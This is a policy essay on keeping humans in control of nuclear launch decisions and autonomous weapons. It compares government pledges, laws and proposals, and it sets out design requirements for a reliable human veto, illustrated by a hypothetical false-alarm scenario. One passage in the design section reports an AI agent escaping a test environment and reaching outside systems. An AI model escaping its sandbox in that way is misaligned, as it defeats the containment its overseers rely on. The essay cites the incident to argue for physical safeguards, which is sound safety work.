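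Developers can let coding agents do so much because most files have backups and an agent can usually try again. American nuclear missiles carry destruct charges on test flights but not in service, partly because an enemy might learn to trigger them, so no one can destroy a missile in flight the way a range officer can during a test.

The successful cases support letting a machine block a nuclear launch more than they support letting it start one. For example, the machine could hold a launch order when independent sensors disagree. Its mistakes would then delay retaliation rather than start a war. But an enemy who knew how the machine worked might try to make the sensors disagree, so commanders would need a way to override its veto.

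## What governments have promised and what the rules require

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. Their statements differ in how much of the launch process they cover, and outsiders cannot verify any of them. The United States has also written a version of this principle into law. Rules for other weapons are looser, and American policy allows weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each shot.

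### The nuclear pledges compared

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). As the Arms Control Association quotes it, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader before the decision, as well as the orders and crew actions that follow.

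In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so both countries could let software assess the warning, draft the options and transmit the order and still be keeping to it, as long as a person made the choice.

| Who and when | Key wording | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
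| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Which actions are critical, and how much involvement is enough |
| US and China, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision" | Warning, advice and execution |
| China, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Which systems are relevant; warning and advice |
| India, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Warning, advice and execution |
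| US, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Whether each critical step needs a person |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | Which steps machines may take over |
| Pakistan, in a statement to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | What "meaningful" requires; warning and advice |

The Trump administration's wording of May 2026 adds "in all cases" but drops "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats it as reaffirming the older policy, which is probably what the new drafters intended. Read strictly, though, the new wording requires only one person in the warning process and another in the launch process.

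Britain's June 2022 defence AI strategy promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The commitment therefore allows for AI in those systems and guarantees only that politicians will keep control of the weapons.

China's 2025 white paper states that the purpose of human control is to prevent "unauthorized actions". That covers a rogue officer or a malfunctioning weapon, but not a leader who gives an authorised order because of a false warning, a danger that the false alarms at NORAD and in Moscow exposed.

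Russia described what it already does. The English text is an unofficial machine translation, so little can be inferred from its exact wording. The Perimeter system would fit the description if its last step is a crew who can decline to launch. In December 2024 Russia told the UN that it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Pakistan used that phrase in its own statement, so the two governments would have trouble agreeing on wording even though they agree on the principle.

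Most of the pledges also leave open whether a person must approve a launch or need only be able to stop one, since "human control" could mean either. The American promises of a human "in the loop" are clearer because they require approval. Under Lowther and McGiffin's automated "dead hand", a president who had chosen the responses months earlier could claim to have honoured the sentence Biden agreed with Xi, because a human had made the decision. The president would find it much harder to claim that a human was in the loop when the system carried the decision out.

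The American pledges apply to decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to start it. That wording might restrict a machine that held back a launch order when sensors disagreed, although pausing an order before any weapon has been fired may not count as terminating nuclear use.

### Advice, and the problem of checking

None of these governments has promised to limit how far AI may shape what a leader sees. The 2022 formula mentions "informing" but calls only for human control and involvement. A warning officer who glances at an AI assessment and forwards it is still involved, as were Skitka's students when they followed a machine's wrong instructions. A state could keep every pledge in the table and still give its leader a false warning that nobody had examined.

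According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. Limits would be hard to verify, because satellites can't see the software in a command centre the way they can see missile silos, and a government could change the software the day after an inspection. Governments also have good reason to refuse inspections, because an enemy who learned how a warning system worked might learn how to fool it.

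The pledges still have some value because officials who oppose a risky project can cite them. Leaders also have their own reasons for keeping the final decision. It is easier to believe that no government will let a machine make the launch decision than that every government will have people carefully review its warnings.

### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. This is broader than the US-China sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

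The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asked them to explain how they carry out these policies, but the explanation is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can withhold almost anything. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states.

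The resolution's preamble describes the dangers better than the national pledges do. It mentions shortened response times, distorted decision-making and AI systems that produce false information. It also mentions automation bias, but as something that affects training data and algorithm design. In the experiments, the people reading the screen showed automation bias, and none of the resolution's demands covers how those people should check what they read.

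The Assembly called for "common understandings" on human control and put the subject on the provisional agenda of its eighty-first session, which began in September 2026. These understandings will be difficult to reach while Russia objects to terms as basic as "forms and degree of human involvement".

### American law on nuclear launches

Congress addressed the issue in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the annual law that sets American defence policy. The section makes it US policy that the use of AI must not undermine the existing principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". Under that principle, weapons should not be launched unless somebody acts to launch them.

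Section 1638 is a statement of policy, however, and the principle applies to carrying out the president's decision. It does not stop AI from producing the warning or advice on which he bases that decision.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stronger language for the fiscal 2027 act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the language would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The text also sets technical requirements for supervising and stopping autonomous weapons, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

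No American official is known to want what the ban would forbid, but it would still be useful because a later administration would have to ask Congress to repeal it before automating the decision. Software could still recommend a launch under the ban. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Her ban would have covered more of the advice a president receives, but it would have been harder to write because computers have helped to aim nuclear missiles for decades and Congress would have to say which programs count as AI.

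The Senate committee's ban is not yet law. The committee advanced its bill 18–9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July a motion to begin debate failed in the full Senate, 50–46. Democrats opposed it over the Iran war and the bill's cost, MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The House passed its own version 219–206 on 22 July.

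Negotiators were still working on the bill's final text in late November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain. The nuclear ban seems less controversial than the rest, since Democrats wrote most of the AI language and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. If the bill fails, section 1638 remains in force.

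### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" judgment

The main American rule for other weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last publicly revised in 2023. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use them must follow the law of war.

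This phrase does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people think it does. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to send a weapon and against what sort of target, even if the weapon then finds the target itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that operators need not be in constant control. The US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances.

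The Pentagon sorts weapons by what the operator does:

| Pentagon category | What the operator does | Closest term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | Authorisation |
| Operator-supervised | Watches the weapon choose and attack, and can stop it | Veto |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then needs no further intervention | Neither, after activation |

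The boundaries are less clear in practice. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected, and the commander may not have authorised that attack.

Policy can also put a weapon in a different category from the one its engineering suggests. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission without help, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. If only a procedure or a software setting imposes that requirement, a commander can remove it quickly. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had a safeguard of this kind in 2003, and an order to bring the launchers to "ready"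 cancelled it.

The directive deals mainly with weapons, while much of the recent change has been in the software that selects targets for them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without an operator. Lavender and Maven would not meet that definition, at least as the armies using them describe their role, because a person approves each strike. But CSIS also wants to cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would probably include both. This wider definition would be more useful, since a human veto is likely to be weakest when approval takes only 20 seconds. However, CSIS wants the rules changed partly so that the United States can field autonomous systems sooner, and it isn't asking for restraint.

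### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version seems to be public as of late November, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A person who can only watch and intervene meets that standard, which suggests a veto rather than approval of each shot. The published text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*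 (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that the update could change American policy radically, but this is a guess because the firm had not seen the update.

The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

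Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo, which does not bind Pentagon staff the way a directive does. But a person can't veto a system's mistakes if nobody is monitoring it. The Senate bill would give more testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

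### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over issues including whether the armed forces could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier that forbids certain uses has something like a veto, but exercises it when signing the contract rather than when a weapon is about to fire.

The administration set out its position four months later in NSPM-11, without naming Anthropic. Agencies must make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

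The government has a good reason to refuse a supplier the power to switch off a system during a war. That power would make the system less certain to work when needed, and the company's executives are outside the chain of command. A restriction agreed in advance is less dangerous, because commanders would know about it and could plan around it. The memorandum does not clearly distinguish the two. The supplier would not be much help to an officer facing a false alarm in either case, since it would know nothing about the evidence on his screen.

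### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. On 21 November, a review conference in Geneva instead gave government experts two years to develop an "instrument". According to Anews, a Turkish news outlet, the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

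Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", and then for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later, states had settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

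Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the Russian and American positions is second-hand. He says the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and that the United States helped to weaken the text. Russia's earlier complaint about undefined terms and the American preference for a flexible standard would both be reasons to resist fixed rules, but there may be others.

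The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the others. It pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive and called the mandate a "significant achievement". She said a binding agreement was still possible.

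Because the experts must work by consensus, Russia or the United States could block a binding text again in 2028. The majority could negotiate a treaty somewhere else, as Løvold recommends, and would probably get stricter rules that way. But a treaty doesn't bind states that stay out of it, and Russia and the United States have the largest nuclear arsenals and some of the most advanced autonomous weapons. Even if both accepted an agreement under this convention, it would deal with conventional weapons and leave nuclear warning and launch to the national pledges.

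## Design requirements for a veto that works under stress

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states broadly agree on keeping people in nuclear decisions but have yet to define which actions people must oversee. The failures in the earlier cases suggest nine requirements. Some, such as cooling a room, cost little, while others would change which weapons a country buys and how it plans to use them.

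### No launch without a human act

If the people who decide are dead, unconscious or out of contact, the weapons should not launch. Engineers can ensure this by making a launch require something only a person can supply, such as a code that no computer in the launch system stores.

The rule has to hold at every step, because a later step can undo it. The Patriot launchers in Iraq were safe on standby until an order to make them ready restored automatic fire. A president's order could cause the same problem if he gives it during an attack but it takes effect hours later. The order should lapse unless he or a successor confirms it at the time of launch, so that his death isn't treated as consent.

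Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, wants any AI that assists early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. An inspector can verify a physical separation more easily than an assurance about how software will behave. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) supports such barriers by citing the OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment in July and reached outside systems. That breach shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that a language model could get into nuclear command.

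How much deterrence is lost by requiring human approval depends on how likely an enemy is to escape retaliation by killing the leaders and cutting their communications. If surviving commanders could order a response after 90% of attacks, a machine that fired by default could raise that figure by at most ten percentage points. It would also carry some risk of firing when a false alarm and a communications failure happened together. Named successors and better-protected command posts could provide part of the same increase without that risk.

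For a country with one large city and a handful of leaders, the figure might be far below 90%, and the temptation to automate would be greater. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless recommends avoiding automated retaliatory launch because it is "highly risky". Delegating authority to several commanders in different places would be less dangerous than automation for such a country, though it has its own risks.

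### Time to decide, and forces that can wait

A command could guarantee a minimum time for thought by holding every launch order for a set period, such as ten minutes, before transmitting it. De-alerting creates a physical delay. For example, if crews store warheads apart from their missiles, a launch takes hours or days to prepare. Reactor designers use a grace period for a similar reason.

A ten-minute hold would in practice end launch on warning, because Blair's timetable leaves the president only about seven minutes to deliberate. The country would have to accept that it might lose its silo missiles, which is tolerable only if other forces would survive. Critics of de-alerting warn that both sides might race to put their weapons back on alert in a crisis, and the side that finished first would have a reason to strike. Submarines already at sea reduce this danger because they can wait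 without needing to be put back on alert.

AI may make waiting harder. Su and colleagues expect that a state may adopt launch on warning if it fears losing its ability to retaliate, and AI that finds hidden forces would feed that fear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, reports one panellist's view that delay can calm a crisis because human diplomacy is slow. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, by contrast, treats speed as an advantage.

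Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, reasonably objects in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that an AI decision aid should be judged by whether it improves on what a president has now, and that under such time pressure it could well do so. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, accepts that AI could give leaders more time but fears that states will respond by shortening the whole process. The minimum interval addresses both points, because a faster briefing would give the president more minutes to think and planners could not use the time saved to bring the deadline forward.

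### A second source of evidence

The person with the veto needs evidence that has not passed through the software they are checking. When a faulty chip produced false missile warnings at NORAD in 1980, other command posts recognised the warnings as false partly because they could take data directly from some of the sensors.

Higgins recommends that decision-makers always be able to compare an AI system's conclusions with other sources. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, and ensuring that early warning can work without AI. The separate algorithms would protect against flawed training data but not against a faulty satellite, because they would all receive its readings. A direct line from the warning officer to the radar station protects against both. The line should not share a network with the warning system, because one intruder could then corrupt both the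 warning and the officer's means of checking it.

Maintaining an old system beside a new one costs money, and crews lose skill on equipment they rarely use. A second channel can also be wrong. If it could trigger an alert by itself, it would add false alarms, so it should be used only to check the first channel's warnings. An enemy might then try to blind the second channel to delay a response, which is another reason to have forces that can survive the delay.

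A hotline to the other government provides a different kind of evidence. The European Leadership Network wants governments to test their hotlines regularly and add procedures for AI incidents. If the other government is willing, it could use the call to quickly explain a missile test or an accidental launch. Its denial of an attack proves little, however, since an attacker would also deny it.

### Permission to refuse

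An officer should know before any alarm whether he may refuse, and on what grounds. Otherwise he has to work out his legal position while missiles seem to be on the way.

Armed forces have not always welcomed questions about whether to trust a launch order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to command a Minuteman missile crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. Neither man had refused an order, but their treatment could have discouraged colleagues from questioning orders or alarms.

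Many airlines have a policy of not punishing pilots who abandon a landing in good faith, even if the landing would have been safe. A nuclear force could give the same protection to a warning officer who reports no confidence in an alarm, and to a senior officer who briefly delays an order because the evidence for it has changed. Investigators would still look into malice or negligence.

A force whose members have the right to refuse may not fire when a lawful leader tells it to, and an officer might use that right to overrule an elected president's policy. Limiting refusals to doubts about the evidence, the order's authenticity or its legality would reduce both problems. The right should belong to people who can see the evidence. Launch crews cannot, so giving them wide discretion would make retaliation less certain without catching many mistakes.

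### Two people, two keys and coded locks

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Public accounts of American land-based missiles describe roughly this sequence:

1. A coded order arrives. Each of the two officers decodes it separately, and they compare their results.
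2. They open a safe with two locks. Each officer knows the combination to only one. The safe holds the launch keys and sealed codes for checking that the order is genuine.
3. If the codes match, the officers enter an unlocking code contained in the order.
4. They turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.
5. A second crew, in another control centre, does the same.

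The unlocking code in the third step works like a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that blocks a weapon from arming until the crew enters a code sent by higher command. The weapon's guards do not have the code, so stealing the weapon or overpowering a guard is not enough to use it. Later versions of the lock shut down after several wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft with little protection.

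Locks and two-person crews protect well against a rogue officer, a thief or a madman, but they also give retaliation more ways to fail. If a launch needs three people and each is available and willing 95% of the time, it will happen only about 86% of the time. Commanders who worry about this may weaken the safeguard. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the unlocking codes set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using that code.

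Two officers in one room are much weaker protection against a false alarm than two who judge independently. If each officer would miss a given error half the time, two independent officers would both miss it a quarter of the time. If they read the same screen and had the same training, both could miss it close to half the time. The students who flew in pairs did no better than those who flew alone. The second officer would be more useful in another building with a different source of data, though a launch would then depend on the communication link between them.

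Neither the two-person rule nor the unlock code stops a lawful but mistaken order from the president. The crew confirms that the order came from him, and the code he sent unlocks the missiles. The president makes the decision, and he is the only person in the American system who acts without a partner.

In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first is genuine, and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. This would help most when the president raises the idea of a strike and there is time to reach both officials. During an apparent attack, either might be dead or unreachable. They might also hear the same briefing as the president and make the same mistake, so at least one person whose consent is required should have seen the sensor data.

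### The person and the room

Existing research already supports some improvements. Heat begins to impair attention above a wet-bulb globe temperature of about 27°C, so a control room should stay below that even if its main power fails. Ventilation should remove everything people breathe out, because carbon dioxide alone poorly explains the harm from stale air. Crews should take turns at the screen, because attention fades within half an hour. Nobody should assess an alarm after a night without sleep if a rested colleague is available. American missile crews have traditionally served 24-hour alerts, and shorter watches would need more trained people. A damaged submarine may be unable to meet any of these requirements.

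A command that expects to lose contact with a crew should also tell it beforehand what silence does and does not mean. The officers on B-59 followed the crisis through American radio stations. The command should back up its instructions with a lock on the weapon. The Iranian operator's instructions also told him not to fire without an order, but his launcher had nothing to prevent it.

Someone must be able to take over when the person holding the veto is impaired. The United States screens people who work with nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' summary, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment says he thinks such programmes should expand as AI enters nuclear command, partly because some people's behaviour has changed after long exchanges with AI systems. He concedes that the existing programme has had lapses.

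A commander who wanted to launch could misuse a rule for replacing impaired officers by declaring a doubting officer unfit and appointing a more willing one. It is safer never to count an officer's removal during an alarm as consent, and to have his replacement start again from the sensor data. The presidency has no comparable procedure that works in minutes. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can remove a president's powers against his will, but they would first have to find and consult one another.

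### What the screen should show

The European Leadership Network sets minimum requirements for using AI in warning systems. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

A warning officer's display should show what each sensor reports, when staff last confirmed that the sensor was working, and which readings the software has discounted. A single confidence figure such as "97%" hides all of this. If the display gives such a figure, it should also show what the figure is based on, which for a nuclear attack is mostly simulations.

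Most presidents could not interpret raw infrared data, so a president needs to be told whether data from any working sensor conflict with the attack warning and what he would lose by waiting. His list of options should include "wait" and show which forces would remain after 30 minutes, an hour and a day. In the Nuclear Biscuit simulation, leaving "no launch" off the list led many players to strike.

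More information takes longer to read, and it led people reviewing AI agents' requests to refuse more legitimate ones. A leader who sees conflicting evidence might also seize on whatever supports what he already wanted to do. These are reasons to test a display on the people who will use it. There is also reason to judge it by their decisions rather than by whether they like it, because in experiments people disliked the designs that helped them most.

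### Drills, refusal rates and near misses

A force can only find out whether its veto works by planting false alarms in realistic exercises and counting how many its crews stop. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software. Few published experiments have done anything like this with nuclear crews.

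The exercises must also include simulated genuine attacks, or a crew could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Many exercises are needed to measure a crew's reliability. A crew that stops 29 planted false alarms in a row has shown, with 95% confidence, that it would stop at least 90% of such alarms. Showing the same for 99% of alarms would take 299 in a row. A force could reach such numbers by pooling results from many crews, provided the alarms varied enough to surprise them.

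In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

Records of near misses fill part of the gap. They should include cases where someone caught an error early, since accident inquiries leave these out. Officers will report their own mistakes only if reporting is safe, so these records depend on protecting those who refuse orders. A force may also want to hide its results, because an enemy who learned that crews refuse 40% of real orders might be more willing to attack. Independent reviewers with security clearances could examine the figures without making them public.

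### What people can still stop after launch

Bombers are the best example of a weapon release that can be recalled. From the late 1950s, American bombers that took off on a warning flew only to a set point, then turned home unless they received a further order. Crews called the procedure "fail-safe". It let commanders protect the aircraft from an attack without deciding to start a war, and a bomber that lost contact would turn back without striking.

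A ballistic missile can't turn round. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and the warheads it releases then coast to their targets. The only way to call off a strike after launch is to destroy the missile or its warheads in flight. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting nuclear missiles with a device that would do this when it received a coded signal.

Frankel's idea of disabling missiles by coded signal after launch would have let a country stop a missile fired by accident, and the codes could be extremely hard to guess. But an enemy might steal the codes, or wrongly believe it had. A president might also launch more readily if he thought he could change his mind. No country is known to have fitted such a system to its deployed missiles, so for land-based missiles the veto has to work before the crews turn their keys. Submarines take longer to fire, which leaves a little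 more time.

### The published proposals compared

The Senate committee's text for the 2027 defence act has the most technical list of requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safes that let people take manual control. The weapons would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets.

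The list covers interface and record-keeping well, but it doesn't guarantee an operator a set amount of time or a second source of evidence. In 2003, a Patriot crew that could supervise, terminate and take manual control still shot down a Tornado.

The committee largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill requires a weapon that goes outside its commander's intended limits to end the attack or seek the operator's input before continuing. But it exempts operator-supervised systems that fire at equipment, such as incoming missiles, to stop sudden or mass attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for this exemption, so the new rules might not cover the weapon with the best-documented failures of supervision.

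The bill also lets the defence secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if he finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. Congress would not have to approve the exemption, but any congressional defence committee could block it by objecting within 30 days. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo that calls the manual override necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", which may refer to this exemption.

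Near-miss reporting is the requirement most likely to become law. According to MeriTalk, the Senate text would create a repository for failures and near misses, and the House bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticises the House draft for not strengthening human control of autonomous weapons.

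The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic assessments of how well a country protects its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, warns that AI may undermine three assumptions that past reviews could make: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. The European Leadership Network wants the reviews to examine whether someone could corrupt an AI system's data or output, and whether people can still interrupt the system.

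An American review of this kind in the early 1990s, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, reportedly recommended the coded locks that the Pentagon later fitted to its missile submarines. Such reviews can lead to changes, but a government chooses whether to hold one, classifies most of the findings and can ignore them.

European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project of the same name with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The partners will draw up specific policy options, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other countries' forces whether they would work there. Kimball, whose organisation is a partner, has himself proposed keeping warning software away from launch authority, creating automatic barriers that block any escalation to nuclear use without human approval, and banning the use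 of AI to select nuclear targets. Armed forces will probably resist that ban, because choosing targets quickly is one of the main things they want AI for.

The Federation of American Scientists uses "firebreaks" in a different sense. It wants agencies to stop a tool introduced for, say, maintenance from gradually taking on more sensitive work without new review, tests and authorisation. It also wants evaluators to test the people and the AI together. Its memo would put the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command in charge of assessing the risks, although both have reasons to want the technology to succeed.

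Saltini and Pan propose setting a numerical limit instead, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year, and letting each country decide how to meet it. Suppose an AI system produces one serious false alarm every ten years. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100 would just meet the limit. But if a single fault defeats all three in one of every 1,000 false alarms, the risk rises to about 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the limit. The calculation helps expose shared faults but is much less useful as proof of safety, because nobody knows the true figures and Saltini and Pan admit that human and organisational failures are hard to quantify.

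| Proposal | What it does best | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate committee text | Requires manual control, monitoring data and records | Time, independent evidence and, probably, some air defences |
| Fail-safe reviews | Examine a whole nuclear system from outside its command | Whether governments act on the findings |
| Kimball's firebreaks | Separate warning software from launch authority | How other countries could check |
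| Federation of American Scientists' options | Test people and AI together and limit new uses | Who would conduct the tests independently |
| Saltini and Pan's limit | Shows how much a shared fault matters | Reliable numbers for human error |

### Eight minutes with one sensor disagreeing

In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear powers have been fighting at sea for a week. Software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data reports, with 97% confidence, that 40 missiles are heading for one country's silos. About ten minutes after the apparent launch, that country's president has eight minutes left before it is too late to fire the silo missiles. The satellites show the launches, but a ground radar that should have detected the missiles by now shows nothing. The software has marked the radar as faulty and discounted its data.

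In a badly designed system, the warning officer sees only "attack, 97%" and passes it on. Everyone in the conference has the same figure. The president sees a clock and three strike options, and chooses an option. The crews receive a valid order, and both officers in each control centre turn their keys. If the alarm is false, the country has started a nuclear war even though a human was involved at every step.

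Now suppose that the display shows the disagreement. The officer knows that the satellites and the software might share a fault, and puts the chance of a real attack at 50%. A working radar would miss an attack like this 5% of the time, and there is one chance in five that the radar is broken. It would then show nothing in 24% of real attacks and in practically every false alarm:

0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 1) ≈ 0.19, or 19%

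He phones the radar station on a separate line, and the staff say the radar is tracking known satellites normally. This leaves only the 5% chance that a working radar would miss the missiles, and the chance that the attack is real falls to about 5%. The call takes a minute. If he had made it several minutes earlier, before the missiles could have risen into the radar's view, the lack of a radar detection would not have helped him judge whether the attack was real.

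If there is a 5% chance that an attack is real, launching makes sense only if holding fire during a real attack would be about 20 times as bad as launching by mistake. For a country with submarines at sea, a mistaken launch is much worse than holding fire during a real attack.

| Requirement | Effect in this case |
| --- | --- |
| No launch by default | Prevents a launch if nobody can reach the president |
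| Forces that can wait | Makes waiting the better choice even at 50% |
| Second source of evidence | Lowers the chance of a real attack from 50% to about 5% |
| Permission to refuse | Lets the officer contradict a 97% figure without fearing for his career |
| Two people and coded locks | None, unless one of the two has seen the radar data |
| Person and room | Makes it more likely that somebody notices the radar |
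| Screen | Reveals the disagreement; otherwise nobody makes the call |
| Drills | Teach the officer that he has time to call |
| Reversibility | Lets the president send up bombers that he can recall |

Surviving forces could change the outcome on their own if the president knows he can wait. The second source of evidence works only with the screen and an officer prepared to use it. Sending up the bombers would protect them and give a frightened president something to order, but the enemy would see them take off and might fear that it was about to be attacked.

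The same arrangements would produce the wrong estimate if the attack were real and the enemy had tampered with the radar so that it seemed to work. The president would wait, and the incoming missiles would destroy the silos and kill many people nearby, whom launching would not have saved. He could then order the submarines to respond, knowing the attack was real. A country with all its weapons in those silos would have lost its means of retaliation, and an enemy who knew that one silent radar could delay the launch would have a strong reason to silence it.
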